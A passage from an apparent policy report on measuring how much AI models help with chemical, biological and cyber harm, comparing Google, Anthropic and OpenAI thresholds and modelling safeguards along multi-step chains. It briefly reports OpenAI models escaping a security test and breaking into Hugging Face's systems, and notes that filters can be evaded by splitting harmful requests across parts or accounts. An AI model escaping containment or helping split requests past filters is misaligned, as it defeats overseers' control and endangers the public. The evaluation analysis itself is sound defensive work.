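These tests matter to a company only if their results bear on its thresholds, and the three leading companies word those differently.

| Threshold | Baseline | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, CBRN | No generative AI | Expected harm rises at severe scale |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | None stated | People with basic technical training get significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
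| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces the scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
| OpenAI, High | Tools available in 2021, for biology | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | New routes have no earlier equivalent | The model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm |

Google's threshold most clearly depends on a changed outcome. It applies to actors with low to medium resources and, as the table shows, requires additional expected harm. Under the product rule, a score on a single step cannot establish that by itself. The company's "early warning evaluations" measure what a model can do, so someone has to convert the results into expected harm, as Righetti did for a hypothetical trial.

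Both thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern what a model can do over a whole chain of steps. Help with writing a protocol would not meet the first threshold if people still could not make or deploy anything. The policy does not define "significantly", so an evaluator could read it as a large proportional gain or a large absolute one. For a novice whose chances of success start very low, the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions.

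Anthropic's second threshold comes closest to naming a limiting step. It applies if the model could let a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates. Such a team already has most of what the project needs, so R is relatively high, and help with the limiting step could produce a large absolute gain. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

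OpenAI defines High capability by its potential to amplify existing routes to severe harm. Taken literally, this is a very low bar, since under the product rule any help with a necessary step amplifies the route. But OpenAI considers outcomes later. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it estimates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place, and doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

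The Critical level instead describes a new route, which may have fewer or different steps, so measuring the steps of the old route would not reveal it. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in computer attacks, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High.

None of these definitions gives a number for the gain. The companies may have good reason for this, since a number would suggest more precision than the tests can provide. But without one, two evaluators with the same results could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a company would find it hard to show that it had not chosen the more convenient reading.

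### Harmless stand-ins

Evaluators cannot legally or ethically test a complete harmful chain. International treaties ban making biological and chemical weapons, and many countries outlaw breaking into computers without the owner's permission. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers "cannot and must not" let anyone carry out such plans, and they accept that this makes any study partly artificial.

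Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the real steps, such as a procedure with a harmless organism or a break-in on a practice network. A good stand-in requires the same skills as the real step and is about as hard. Small differences in difficulty compound across steps. If five stand-ins each have a quality of 0.6 and the real steps have 0.5, the trial will overstate the chance of overall success by a factor of about 2.5. The proportional gain from AI is less sensitive to this error, which cancels if AI multiplies the quality of each stand-in and its real step by the same factor.

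Some steps have no good stand-in, such as obtaining controlled materials or avoiding the police. Evaluators can ask experts to estimate these, as Amazon did, but they should keep the estimates separate from the measurements so that readers can see how much of the result is guesswork. For example, they could report that AI raised the chance of completing the four tested steps from 5 to 10 percent, and that experts put the chance of completing the rest at between 1 and 20 percent. The absolute gain in the chance of completing every step would then be between 0.05 and 1 percentage point, a wide range that comes from the experts' estimates.

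Even harmless tests need precautions. CSIS warns against reproducing real conditions too closely, citing the OpenAI models that escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Publishing a test's details can also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose as much about a task's design as they safely can, including how they chose the task. Some omissions are hard to justify on safety grounds. Ho and Berg observe that the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial would have been of little use to an attacker, and that readers needed it to interpret the threshold.

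### Safeguards on one necessary step

The product rule applies to safeguards as well as to help. If a safeguard reduces the quality of any necessary step by 90 percent, the chance of overall success falls by the same proportion. In the five-step chain from earlier, with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, overall success is 3.24 percent. A safeguard that stops nine in ten of those who would have passed the first step reduces this to 0.32 percent, and so does an equally effective safeguard on the fifth.

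Help with an easy step therefore adds little to overall success, but a safeguard on that step can reduce it greatly. Perfect help with the first step multiplies overall success by only 1.11, while a safeguard can reduce that step's quality to zero. Under the weakest-link rule, a safeguard that cut the first step's quality to 9 percent would reduce overall success only from 10 to 9 percent.

Musheno recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening. If the product rule holds, safeguards at another necessary step can work just as well, because a tenfold reduction in the chance of success at one step fully offsets a tenfold gain at another. A government can therefore choose whichever necessary step is cheapest to protect and hardest to avoid.

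The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides safeguards against biological misuse into those built into the model, those in the system around it, and those in society. The first two include training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. At best, they return an actor's chance of success to what it would be without AI. Safeguards in society can reduce it below that baseline. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at the fifth step from 10 to 50 percent, and the overall chance from 3.24 to 16.2 percent. Refusals that always worked would bring the overall chance back to 3.24 percent. A safeguard in society that stopped nine in ten people at the first step would bring it down to 1.6 percent, even if everyone still had the AI's help.

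The Forum's main example of a societal safeguard is the screening of orders and customers by companies that make DNA to order. It calls this "a critical chokepoint" between a digital design and a physical product. But it adds that screening is not legally required, not every supplier does it, and the lists of dangerous sequences may be incomplete.

Those gaps matter because a safeguard lowers the whole chain's chance of success only to the extent that the actor can't get around it. Suppose screening stops 95 percent of dangerous orders, but an actor has an even chance of finding a supplier that doesn't screen. The chance of getting past the step is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or about 53 percent. If every supplier screened, screening would cut the chance of success to a twentieth, but here it cuts it only by about half. Persuading the remaining suppliers to screen would lower that chance far more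 than improving the screening at those that already do.

An AI safety filter that judges each request separately has the same weakness as a step-level test. The Forum warns that people may get past a filter by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless, or by spreading the parts over several accounts. To measure how much a safeguard reduces overall success, an evaluator would have to give one group the protected model and another the unprotected one, and have both attempt the whole chain of stand-ins.
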